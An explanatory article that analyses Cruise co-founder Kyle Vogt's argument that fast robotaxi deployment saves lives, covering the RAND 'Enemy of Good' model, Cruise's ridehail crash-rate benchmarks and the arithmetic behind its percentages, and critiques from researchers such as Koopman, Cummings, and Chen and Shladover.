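# Kyle Vogt's argument that fast driverless deployment saves lives

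## Vogt's case for deploying driverless cars quickly

Kyle Vogt is an engineer who co-founded Cruise, a San Francisco developer of driverless cars, in 2013, after co-founding the live-video company that became Twitch. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 for $1 billion, including performance incentives, and held 90% of it in late 2024, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Vogt became Cruise's chief executive for the second time in early 2022, after a few years as its chief technology officer, and resigned in November 2023. During that term he argued to reporters and conference audiences that human drivers kill so many people that cities should welcome driverless cars quickly rather than wait for perfect ones.

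A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. A driverless mile is a mile on a public road with nobody behind the wheel, as opposed to a test mile, when an employee is ready to take over. The crash rate of a group of vehicles is the number of crashes that involve them per million miles. The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers used for comparison with a driverless fleet. Choosing that benchmark is hard because people leave many small collisions unreported and because crashes are more frequent per mile on city streets than on country roads.

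Two California agencies regulated Cruise's cars in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to operate driverless cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to carry paying passengers across the whole city, over the objections of the fire and police departments (Mission Local, 2023). But eight days later, after several incidents that included a collision with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

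### The argument in Vogt's words

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans every year.
2. A safer alternative now exists.
3. That alternative improves and spreads only through use on public roads.
4. So delay costs the lives that driverless cars would have saved, and perfection is the wrong standard for admitting them.

Vogt made these points separately over about seven years, some more carefully than others, rather than presenting them as a proof like this.

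Vogt's argument drew on road deaths from the start. *Driven in the Valley* (Griffith, 2016), a profile published shortly after the sale of Cruise to GM, reports that he cited the 35,000 American road deaths of the previous year and defended the sale by saying that GM could build his cars in large numbers: "We want to have the highest possible social impact." The best-known version of the argument came in March 2023, when *The CEO of GM's Cruise thinks driverless cars will rule the road* (Wahba, 2023) quoted him as saying that Americans were killing "an entire football stadium" of people a year through distracted driving. That is roughly the toll of all American road crashes, including those caused by drunk and speeding drivers.

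Society had turned a blind eye to those deaths, Vogt went on, because it had no better alternative. "Now there is one." His view had changed since 2019, when he called human driving a "pretty high standard" in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Kyle Vogt*. People are excellent at handling unexpected situations, he said then, "whereas computers are the opposite". He said nobody could earn money from driverless cars until they were at least as good as human drivers, and the whole industry was waiting for that. By September 2023 he considered the threshold crossed, and he told the technology conference TechCrunch Disrupt that crash data regulators already had showed driverless cars "beating humans on the most important metric, which is safety". Cruise had by then published supporting figures, including 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million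 driverless miles.

Vogt's remarks on improvement through use are more scattered, with the fullest account in the 2019 interview. Cruise's engineers looked for events that were uncomfortable or could lead to a safety problem, sorted them into categories, reworked the software, and repeated this "over and over and over again". He saw no reason in principle why the cars should level off near human ability, and thought they might become 20 or even 1,000 times better. The Robot Report noted that he also believed testing in the hardest places first would bring Cruise to large scale faster than starting with easy ones. By 2023 he was citing the pace of improvement to answer critics. San Francisco's transportation officials had sent protest letters to the Public Utilities Commission that January, urging it to slow the expansion. In an interview with Guzman for *Cruise says it doesn’t need a greenlight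 from federal highway regulators* (2023), Vogt replied that the city's metrics were "backwards" and that the technology was changing too fast for such letters to describe the current cars.

Vogt also thought people would come to accept driverless cars by using them. Cruise's research in San Francisco had found that 47% of riders were apprehensive before their first trip and 92% began to feel safe after it, so he saw the company's job as letting people try the cars.

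The word "only" in the third step makes the claim stronger than Vogt's own, though. Part of the improvement he described in 2019 came from added test coverage and newly constructed scenarios, neither of which requires an empty driver's seat. Cars with safety drivers also collect road data. If a company can learn most of what it needs that way, holding back driverless service does much less harm than the argument implies.

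Vogt spoke most bluntly about perfection in September 2023, after the fleet had been halved and the San Francisco city attorney had asked the state to reconsider its approval. He said at TechCrunch Disrupt that cities "serious about safety" should be "rolling out the red carpet" for driverless cars, and that "we cannot expect perfection; there still will be collisions". Earlier that month he had complained to the Washington Post of a "double standard". In the passages that Jalopnik's *Cruise CEO Thinks The Robotaxi Hate Is 'Overblown'* reproduced, he weighed a 15-minute traffic jam of stalled robotaxis against a "massive and quite measurable public benefit", and pointed out that nobody had been seriously hurt in several million miles. He also regarded the political question as closed, telling reporters that "the people have spoken", as SFist quoted him, because more people had written to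 the commission in favour than against.

In the remarks that reporters quoted, Vogt did not say how many more people would die if deployment were delayed by a month or a year. When he complained in March 2023 that the United States was "moving too slowly", he was talking about Chinese competitors getting ahead. The same week, he told Guzman that Cruise was "not blocked on any major permits" at the federal level for its existing cars. The federal difficulty concerned the Origin, a planned shuttle without a steering wheel.

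Other people had stated the delay argument outright years earlier. Mark Rosekind, then head of the federal road-safety regulator, asked a symposium in 2016, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) presents a scholarly version, that whatever slows automation harms the people who die in the interim, and calls it perhaps the strongest argument against spending any time on the ethics of these cars. The paper replies that the public might reject a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died, that saving the most lives is only one view of what matters, and that cars that behave unacceptably would lose the trust on which their spread depends.

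Cruise came closer than Vogt, its chief executive, to saying explicitly that fast deployment saves lives. In a release on its first million driverless miles, Cruise (2023) put the heading "Our Mission Is Urgent" over a list of statistics, beginning with nearly 46,000 American road deaths in 2022, and promised to expand "as soon as possible". It also cited a projection of 600,000 lives saved, discussed below.

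Vogt repeated the general theme when he resigned on 19 November 2023, less than a month after the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits over a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In his farewell email, quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise's CEO Resigns* (2023), he cited more than 250,000 driverless rides and wrote that the status quo on the roads "sucks", with "something far better around the corner". In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (Krisher, 2024) reports that GM cited the time and money needed for growth and an increasingly competitive market. Vogt responded on the social network X that "GM are a bunch of dummies". The NZ Herald report of that post does not quote him on lives lost or on Waymo, which was expanding at the time.

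### The RAND study and the figure of 600,000 lives

The number in Cruise's release goes back to *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 policy modelling study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute. They compared allowing automated cars onto the consumer market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, levels they thought some people might call nearly perfect.

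Kalra and Groves ran a simple model of future road deaths under many sets of assumptions. Their *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) lists the inputs a user must supply: how much Americans would drive in a future without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars will become, when and how widely automated cars will spread, whether they will lead people to travel more, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether cars already sold can receive the safety improvements. From these inputs, which it does not predict, the model calculates deaths per year with and without automation.

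RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 futures that the researchers examined:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with humans | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | about 90% better by 2035 | little left to gain |
| Time until they cover 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
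| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Deploying early saves about 520,000 more lives than deploying late. The late cars are far safer on their first day and are adopted faster, but they save nobody during the 20-year wait. The early cars save few people at first, but they improve as they spread.

Kalra and Groves found that introducing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the futures they explored in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The two policies saved roughly the same number of lives only where cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which they judged implausible. The result therefore depends heavily on the claim that cars need widespread use to improve quickly. That claim is an input to the model, so the model cannot settle whether simulation and supervised testing could produce most of the improvement instead.

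Cruise wrote that, according to RAND, deploying cars "on average ten percent safer" than human drivers could prevent 600,000 deaths over 35 years. That number is within the study's range, though RAND's article and the report's abstract give somewhat different figures, namely the totals in the table and a loss of "more than half a million lives" from waiting in some cases. But a reader of Cruise's sentence would think that a small safety advantage prevents all 600,000 deaths, when most of that total depends on assumed later progress. In the study, 10% safer is the standard for entry, and in RAND's example the cars become 90% safer within 15 years. If cars that stayed 10% safer had replaced every human driver in the country on the first day, they would have prevented a tenth of some 46,000 deaths a year, or about 160,000 over 35 years.

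Cruise also left out the reservations. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's own view that admitting cars just better than the average driver "may be too permissive", given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives. Kalra was more pointed in RAND's article. A backlash after a crash by even a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt, she said, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". On that reasoning hasty deployment can itself be a cause of delay. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

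Each policy in the study also assumes that somebody knows how safe the cars are on the day they are introduced, an assumption that matters for Cruise in particular. Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted method for determining this.

### How many lives, and when

A rough formula puts sizes on the claims:

lives saved per year = miles driven × human death rate × reduction in deaths

Crashes killed 32,028 people in the United States in 2013, and Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year (Fortune, 2016). The death rate for human driving is therefore roughly 1 per 100 million miles.

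Cruise's fleet had covered roughly 4 million driverless miles by the time of the dispute in 2023. At the national rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused 0.04 deaths over that distance, so even a flawless fleet would have saved only about 0.04 lives. The absence of deaths over those miles is also almost no evidence about the last term of the formula, since average human drivers would almost certainly have killed nobody over the same distance. Susan Paddock, a RAND statistician, warned in 2016 that even 10 million miles would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, a car would have to drive 482 million kilometres (300 million miles) without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver.

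Vogt's ambitions imply much larger numbers. He told Wahba that he wanted at least a million robotaxis by 2030. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, several times what an average American drives, the fleet would cover 50 billion miles a year, a distance over which human drivers cause about 500 deaths. The mileage is a modest guess. Vogt said on a GM earnings call in July 2023, quoted by Wolf Street, that a robotaxi could work 20 hours a day, and on that schedule it would need to average only 7 miles an hour.

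The robotaxis would save 50 of the 500 if they were 10% safer and 450 if they were 90% safer. The true figure could be lower because the national death rate includes fast rural roads where robotaxis did not operate, and because some of a robotaxi's miles are empty trips to the next passenger that replace nobody's driving.

The same calculation applies to the decisions regulators faced. Cruise had about 300 cars in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. Taking 150 of them off the road for a year would remove 7.5 million miles of driving, over which human drivers would cause 0.075 deaths. On the July earnings call, Vogt said that a city could absorb "several thousand" robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 would replace human driving that kills one or two people a year.

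So the DMV's order directly led to almost no additional deaths, and a defender of the delay argument has to argue instead that holding back a small fleet now postpones the large one later. This is a serious argument. If adoption slips by one year, the number of lives lost by any later date equals the number that would have been saved in the year before that date, when the fleet is largest. With a million robotaxis, that is up to 500 lives. If cars 90% safer than human drivers cover 80% of American miles, as in RAND's early scenario, it is around 33,000 at today's death toll.

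But a restriction in one city changes the pace of national deployment only if progress depends on that city, and Vogt gave reasons to doubt that it does. He told the TechCrunch audience that Cruise was operating in 15 cities, called Austin the company's "tip of the spear", and said that the places most willing to have the technology would get it first. His record of predicting scale is also poor. When Fridman asked in 2019 how long it would take for hundreds of thousands of fully autonomous vehicles to be on the roads, he guessed "less than five years". Four years later, in March 2023, Cruise had about 160 driverless cars.

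## How Cruise calculated that its cars crashed less than people

Cruise published two sets of figures in support of Vogt's claim that a safer alternative to human drivers now existed. The first, from April 2023, covered the million driverless miles the fleet had completed by February, nearly all in San Francisco. Cruise reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar environment, 92% fewer collisions in which they were the primary contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

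The last two labels are Cruise's own. A car was the primary contributor if it contributed more to the collision than the other party did. A collision carried a meaningful risk of injury if it was severe enough that someone might need medical examination or treatment, even if nobody was hurt.

The cars had 36 collisions. In five, a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle made contact with a stationary Cruise car, with no reported injuries. According to IoT World Today's *GM’s Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*, Cruise considered its car the primary contributor in only two collisions. In one, the car failed to recognise that a van was turning right, and in the other it left too little room when merging into a lane occupied by a utility truck.

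Cruise counted one collision with a reported injury. Its car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another driver came straight through a turn-only lane at more than 40 mph, on a road with a limit of 25. The police held the other driver responsible, though Cruise still changed its software and issued a recall. The commentator Brad Templeton, in *Waymo And Cruise have Both Hit 1M Miles With No Driver*, wrote that the Cruise car had frozen during the turn and made the crash worse. If so, a car can contribute to a serious crash and still not appear in the primary-contributor count. (Templeton also put the number of injury crashes at two or more, but he had no details of any beyond this one.)

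### Why Cruise rejected the national crash rate

The usual American crash statistic is the total miles people drive in a year divided by the number of reported crashes. In 2021 that was one crash per 515,000 miles. By that measure, Cruise's cars crashed more than 18 times as often as people.

Cruise had good reasons to reject the comparison with the national crash rate. At that rate, someone who drives 11,000 miles a year, about the American average, would have a collision only once in about 45 years, fender benders included. That is hard to believe, especially of city drivers. The rate counts each crash once, but about 90% of reported crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the number of drivers who crash is much higher. The rate also leaves out unreported collisions and includes many miles on quiet rural roads and highways, both of which lower it.

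Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) reported in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that the average police-reported crash in 2022 involved 1.78 vehicles. The usual statistic counts crashes instead of vehicles, so it understates how often a human driver crashes by almost half. The arithmetic is simple and the point is sound, although all of them worked for Waymo, which had the same interest as Cruise in getting this right.

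Instead of the national figure, Cruise used a rate of one collision in "fewer than 20,000 miles", or about 50 per million. The rate came from a study of drivers for ridehail services such as Uber and Lyft. Cruise gave the number as an approximation in April and released the research behind it five months later.

### The Michigan and Virginia Tech study

Flannagan and colleagues (2023) published that research as a white paper, *Establishing a Crash Rate Benchmark Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Human Ridehail Data*. Carol Flannagan is a research professor at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, which worked with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, GM and Cruise. The white paper gives another reason for not using national data. Crash records show what kind of place a crash happened in, but mileage records lack the same detail, so the two can't be combined to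 give a crash rate for urban ridehail driving.

The researchers recorded ridehail drivers in San Francisco during their normal work from 2016 to 2018. They left out some faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 mph, to match the area where Cruise first meant to operate. Michigan's fleet was large and belonged to Maven, a GM subsidiary. Virginia Tech's was much smaller but had more precise instruments, and some of its cars belonged to their drivers. Some cars were in both fleets so that the researchers could compare the two ways of detecting a crash.

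Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, list what each fleet recorded. They are transport researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the California DMV sponsored their work. The merged column below gives the study's final estimate, but its crash count is calculated from the rate and the mileage.

| | Michigan fleet | Virginia Tech fleet | Merged |
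|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1,149 | 89 | – |
| Miles | 5,424,077 | 415,901 | 5,611,765 |
| Crashes | 196 | 21 | about 364 |
| Crashes per million miles | 36.2 | 50.5 | 64.9 |

The merged rate is higher than the rate of either fleet, which can be correct because each team missed some crashes. Suppose two methods monitor the same cars. One detects 10 crashes, the other detects 8, and 5 crashes are on both lists. The second method found half of the crashes detected by the first, so it probably found about half of all crashes. That puts the true total at around 16, although the two lists together contain only 13. Cruise built a more elaborate model to estimate the true total. It treated crashes as random events with a steady average rate (a Poisson distribution) and separated the crashes of cars in both fleets from those of cars in only one.

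After the correction, the merged rate implies 364 crashes, but the two fleets recorded at most 217 between them. The researchers therefore inferred at least 40% of the crashes in the benchmark. The inferred crashes are all minor, since Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* explains that the fleets' crash rates differed only in the lightest category of crash.

This makes the result sensitive to how well the researchers matched the two sets of records. Chen and Shladover suspect that some records that did not match exactly described the same crash, which was then counted twice. In the example above, failing to match one of the five shared crashes would raise the estimate from 16 to 20. Chen and Shladover also found it unclear how the researchers decided which crashes had happened inside the study area. The white paper gives a "high confidence" rate for a small part of San Francisco,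 but the researchers then chose a higher rate for the whole city. Either problem would make human drivers look worse than they are.

It is also hard to say what counted as a crash. Scanlon and colleagues called the threshold "generally unclear". Their own estimate for San Francisco, from police records with a correction for unreported crashes, was only 10.5 to 17.6 crashes per million miles. They could not tell whether the gap arose because they had corrected too little or because the white paper had counted lighter contacts. Under the test that Cruise applied to the national figure, 64.9 crashes per million miles means that someone driving 11,000 miles a year would crash every 17 months. That is believable for San Francisco only if many of the crashes are very minor bumps.

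Cruise derived the other two benchmarks itself. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, it counted those in the more severe categories, which began at a threshold of 5 mph. That threshold was based on the capabilities of Michigan's recording equipment rather than on medical evidence. The Michigan fleet had 60 such crashes and the Virginia Tech fleet had 6, which gives a rate of 11.76 per million miles. Cruise saw no sign that either team had missed any. For primary contribution, it assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes, so it halved the overall rate to 32.45 per million miles.

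In a press release on 27 September, Cruise (2023) used the new benchmarks to raise all three claims to 65% fewer collisions, 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the primary contributor, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

### Working back from the percentages

The September claims cover the same million miles as the April ones, so the improvement cannot have come from the cars. The percentages and human collision rates that Cruise reported imply how many of its own collisions it counted. In April, a rate 54% below the human benchmark of 50 per million miles meant 23 collisions. Against the new benchmark of 64.9, the same 23 collisions are a 65% reduction, which is what Cruise claimed in September. Cruise therefore seems to have left out 13 of its 36 collisions. With all 36 included, the reduction from the new benchmark is 45%.

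| | April claim | September claim | Human benchmark per million miles | Implied Cruise collisions | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 54% | 65% | 64.9 | 23 | 47% to 78% |
| Primary contributor | 92% | 94% | 32.45 | 2 | 78% to 99% |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% | 74% | 11.76 | 3 | 25% to 95% |

The counts in this table are inferences, although the press also reported two collisions in which a Cruise car was the primary contributor. The confidence intervals, calculated from those counts, show the range of true reductions consistent with the observed number of collisions, given that small counts vary a lot by chance.

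For its April benchmarks, Cruise probably took the rate for all crashes from the smaller Virginia Tech fleet, which had just 21 crashes, and the rate for crashes with a meaningful risk of injury from the larger Michigan fleet. The Virginia Tech fleet alone had one crash per 19,805 miles, which fits "fewer than 20,000" and gives 54%. The Michigan fleet alone had 11.06 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, which gives 73%.

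Injury risk matters most for Vogt's argument, since he was talking about deaths, but it is also where the evidence is weakest. Human drivers would have had about 12 collisions that risked injury in a million miles, and Cruise's cars had 3. If Cruise classified the collisions correctly, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction could be as small as a quarter, or 22% after also allowing for chance in the 66 human crashes.

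### Choices that moved the result

The largest choice was which of the 36 collisions to count. Cruise explained that its sensors can detect the lightest tap of a hand and that its staff follow a standard procedure after every contact, whereas people do not report such things. To make the two sides comparable it looked at how the vehicle had moved, whether safety features such as airbags had deployed, and what the official collision reports contained. Some filter of this kind is clearly necessary. How much it matters depends on the benchmark:

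| Cruise collisions counted | Against the Michigan fleet | Against the Virginia Tech fleet | Against the merged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 36% fewer | 54% fewer | 65% fewer |
| 36 | under 1% fewer | 29% fewer | 45% fewer |

Comparing all 36 with the Michigan fleet is unfair to Cruise, because Michigan's equipment missed light contacts that a driverless car would record. But Cruise's September comparison also has a problem. In April, Cruise counted only those of its own collisions that the instruments in the human-driven cars could have detected. In September it raised the human rate to include minor crashes those instruments had missed, but it appears to have kept its own count at 23. If the missing human crashes were lighter than the ones the instruments caught, Cruise should have added back some of its own light contacts. In that case the fair figure is between 45% and 65%, even if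 one accepts the merged rate.

A similar mismatch may affect the injury-risk claim. In the human data, Cruise put every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist in one of the severe categories. Its own record had five collisions with people outside vehicles, plus the left-turn crash that injured someone. By the same rule, its cars had at least six collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and as many as eight if the other two that Cruise seems to have counted were separate events. The reduction would then be between 32% and 49%, and neither figure would rule out the possibility that the cars did no better than people. Cruise might reasonably answer that a person touching a parked or waiting car would never have appeared in the human data, but then the 74% reduction depends on a judgement about a handful of contacts.

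Cruise also decided who was to blame for each of its collisions. It investigated what had happened and whether defensive driving could have avoided the crash, partly to find things to fix. It assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for 50% of their crashes, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles and one party is generally mainly responsible. The assumption itself is reasonable, because one responsible party among 1.8 vehicles gives 56%, so Cruise if anything slightly understated human blame. Human drivers were also responsible for slightly more than half of the Virginia Tech crashes.

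The difficulty is that Cruise, which had a stake in the answer, judged its own cars' responsibility case by case but used a rule of thumb for human drivers. If it had applied the same rule to its own cars, the reduction would have been 65%, the same as for all collisions. The claimed reduction is larger because Cruise found its cars mainly responsible for only 2 of 23 collisions. That finding could well be right, since cars that wait at junctions do get hit from behind. The claim also does not depend much on the exact number, since 5 such collisions would still be 85% fewer than for human drivers. Checking the finding further would require an independent review of the crash reports.

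Cruise had a good reason to use the merging model, since each team had missed crashes, and academic researchers put their names to the result. But Cruise built the model, and its own cars were being compared. The model raised the human rate from 50.5, the higher of the two recorded rates, to 64.9, which accounts for the whole rise from 54% to 65%.

People and driverless cars also drove their miles at different times. The human data are from 2016 to 2018, and the driverless miles began in late 2021. Cruise said human driving had worsened in the meantime, in which case the older data make people look safer than they had become. The time of day probably favours the cars. Templeton wrote in early 2023 that all of Cruise's passenger service ran late at night, although staff had begun to take rides by day. Chen and Shladover point out that cars driving at night encounter fewer other road users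 and easier traffic. Flannagan and colleagues themselves list time of day among the conditions that a comparison should match.

Ridehail drivers were a sensible comparison because robotaxis do the same job, but they are not average drivers. According to Chen and Shladover, they are more often young and male and work longer hours, all of which raises their risk. In its September press release, Cruise limited its claim to "the ridehail drivers in the study", but in April it had written that its cars "outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco by a large margin", which the data cannot support. Leaving out roads above 35 mph was fair to both sides, but it limited the comparison to slow streets, where a crash is less likely to kill anyone.

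In the same April release, Cruise conceded that its record was "still in the early stages of gaining the statistical power" that many millions more miles would bring, but it called the results "compelling evidence" that driverless cars were already making roads safer. By September, Cruise could have made a more precise estimate, because its fleet had covered roughly 4 million driverless miles by around that time, but its new claims still used only the first million. If the rate of collisions with a meaningful risk of injury had stayed the same, the cars would have had 12 such collisions, compared with 47 for human drivers, and the confidence interval would have narrowed from 25–95% to 55–87%.

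## How analysts and critics judged the argument and the figures

In July 2023, a month before the Public Utilities Commission voted on paid service across San Francisco, Cruise ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and several local papers with the red headline "Humans are terrible drivers". Dnistran (2023) reports in *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* that Cruise wrote that 42,795 Americans had died in car crashes the year before. Cruise also said its own cars never drove distracted, drowsy or drunk, and were the primary contributor in 92% fewer collisions. Posky, in *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized*, quotes another line saying the cars were "designed to save lives".

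Cruise had thus put a national death toll next to a percentage that rested on two collisions, neither of them fatal.

Joan Claybrook, who ran the federal road-safety regulator in the late 1970s, called it "unscrupulous" to use road deaths to promote an "unproven and unsafe product". It was fair to call the product unproven. As evidence that it was unsafe, she cited robotaxis that had disrupted police work, hampered firefighters and blocked streets. Those are real harms, but they don't show whether the cars crash more than human drivers do.

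### Reading every crash report

Marginal Revolution's *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers* (2023) quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who went through every crash report that Cruise and Waymo had filed in California that year, along with their earlier reports on driverless cars. Lee counted 102 crashes in roughly 6 million driverless miles. Nearly all were low-speed collisions that posed no serious danger, and in a large majority the other driver seemed to be at fault. Waymo's worst mistakes included sideswiping an abandoned shopping cart. Lee was less impressed by Cruise's record, but he still saw reason to think its technology was as good as human drivers and perhaps better.

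Lee's total works out at 17 crashes per million miles. That is 74% below the human benchmark Cruise adopted later that month, but near the top of the range Scanlon and colleagues estimated for human drivers in San Francisco (10.5 to 17.6). The raw rate therefore does little to show whether the driverless cars were safer than human drivers. Lee's favourable verdict depends on his judgement of how minor the crashes were and who caused them, which he based on descriptions written by the companies.

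Lee concluded that policymakers should let the experiment continue, because at scale a technology safer than human drivers would save many lives. Most of Cruise's critics could have accepted this conclusion, which is more modest than Vogt's argument for deploying quickly. In *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), the city's transport agency (SFMTA) and two other departments asked the commission either to postpone its decision or to expand Cruise's service in stages, lifting limits on hours, area and fleet size as the data showed improvement. Vogt doesn't address that request when he says that "we cannot expect perfection".

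### Whether the choice was a real one

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years and is the main author of an industry safety standard for the cars. He responded to the advertisement within days in *AV Safety and the False Dilemma Fallacy* (2023) on his blog Safe Autonomy. He thought the industry was offering the public a choice between human drivers who kill and immature robotaxis that stay sober but make other mistakes. That choice left out automatic emergency braking, which he thought was contributing far more to safety at the time, as well as public transit, lower speed limits, street design, seat belts and measures against drunk driving.

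A city can lower its speed limits and admit robotaxis in the same year, and GM is unlikely to have spent its robotaxi budget on street safety instead. But the safer ordinary cars and streets become, the fewer lives are lost with each year that robotaxis are delayed.

The omission of transit matters more. San Francisco's agencies cited research that ridehail services can increase vehicle trips by 43% to 61%, because some passengers would otherwise have taken transit, cycled, walked or stayed at home. If robotaxis have the same effect, then even at the lower figure 143 robotaxi trips replace 100 car trips, and robotaxis must be 30% safer than human drivers to keep the number of crashes level. This calculation ignores the risks of walking and cycling. The problem does not arise where robotaxis replace trips that Uber drivers already make, because the extra trips are already happening.

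Koopman also disputed the premise that a safer alternative already existed. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a House subcommittee on 26 July, he granted that computers might never drink or text at the wheel, but he called them "notoriously brittle" in situations outside their training. Robotaxis had run over charged fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along a street and, in Cruise's case, hit a stopped bus. Human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, go about 100 million miles per death. Removing human errors therefore improves safety only if the new errors do less harm than the old ones did. The law professor Matthew Wansley also says in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* that these vehicles "will make errors that human drivers would not make".

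A defender of Vogt can answer that only the total matters, and that a company can correct an error in every car at once. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after the bus collision in March 2023, and there is no equivalent way to correct drunk drivers. San Francisco's agencies noted a drawback of shared software, which is that one violation could count as 200 if every car would have made the same mistake. Both points are right. Fleet-wide repair is an advantage, but it comes only after somebody has found the flaw, and with a driverless fleet that can happen in traffic.

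Koopman told the subcommittee that there was "no evidence yet" that automated driving would improve the national death rate. That was true in July 2023, because driverless fleets had covered far too few miles to tell. He also said that no independently vetted data showed any safety benefit, which is easier to dispute. Chen and Shladover describe a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 0.78 property-damage claims per million driverless miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. But Waymo took part in that study, the human mileage was an estimate, and the results are not evidence about Cruise.

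A better reply is that it is circular to demand proof that driverless cars reduce deaths. The proof takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and a company can't drive that far if regulators hold its fleet back until it has the proof.

Koopman proposed that companies keep an employee in each car, as a safety driver or a passenger-seat attendant, until they had shown that the disruptive faults were gone. In the meantime, they would publish monthly results, on measures chosen in advance, to show that their cars were no worse than human drivers. Chen and Shladover found some support for this approach. Supervised test cars in San Francisco drove 9.2 million miles from 2020 to 2022 with 15.7 crashes per million miles, almost the same rate as Uber's drivers, so the companies had already gained a lot of road experience without an obvious increase in crashes.

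Paying attendants to supervise the cars can slow the rollout, and when a safety driver takes over, engineers must work out what the car would have done next. Even so, the possibility that cars could improve under supervision is the best reason to doubt Vogt's argument, because the RAND result assumes that they need wide deployment to improve.

### Crash rates that point in opposite directions

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to the federal regulator, compared the crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox from December 2021 to November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that she found about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo, as many as 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox, compared with nearly 1,400 for ridehail drivers and 224 for average drivers on roads other than interstates.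 By these figures, Cruise crashed about twice as often as ridehail drivers, while Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than ridehail drivers.

Cummings and Cruise largely agree on how often Cruise's cars crash but disagree on how often human drivers do. Cummings's rate for the cars comes to 30 crashes per million miles. Cruise recorded 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles and seems to have counted 23 of them. For human ridehail drivers, Cummings gives a rate of 14 crashes per million miles, while Cruise gives 64.9.

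| Human drivers, with crashes per million miles | Cruise at 23 | Cruise at 30 | Cruise at 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average outside interstates (2.24) | 10 times as many | 13 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Ridehail drivers, Cummings (14) | 1.6 times as many | 2.1 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| Ridehail drivers, Cruise (64.9) | 65% fewer | 54% fewer | 45% fewer |

Changing the Cruise figure shifts the answer somewhat, but changing the human figure reverses it.

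The human rates differ so much because they are based on different events. Chen and Shladover calculated a ridehail rate of 15.5 per million miles, close to Cummings's, from the 2,158 San Francisco crashes that Uber reported for 2020. In all but five of those, somebody alleged damage or injury. Cruise's benchmark also includes light bumps that only instruments detected and others inferred with a model. Driverless companies must report every crash to the federal regulator, however slight, so comparing their reports with Uber's is unfair to them. Chen and Shladover accept that the true rate for human drivers is probably higher than 15.5.

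Their own figures for Cruise are worse than Cummings's, at 58.6 crashes per million miles in unpaid pilot service and 63.9 in paid service. The pilot figure is doubtful because they took the crashes from a federal database of driverless crashes in the city but the miles only from reports to the commission, which leave out the many driverless miles Cruise drove under DMV permits. The paid figure doesn't have this problem, but it rests on just 17 crashes. The paid rate is four times Uber's and almost exactly equal to Cruise's human benchmark, so it can look very bad or ordinary depending on the comparison.

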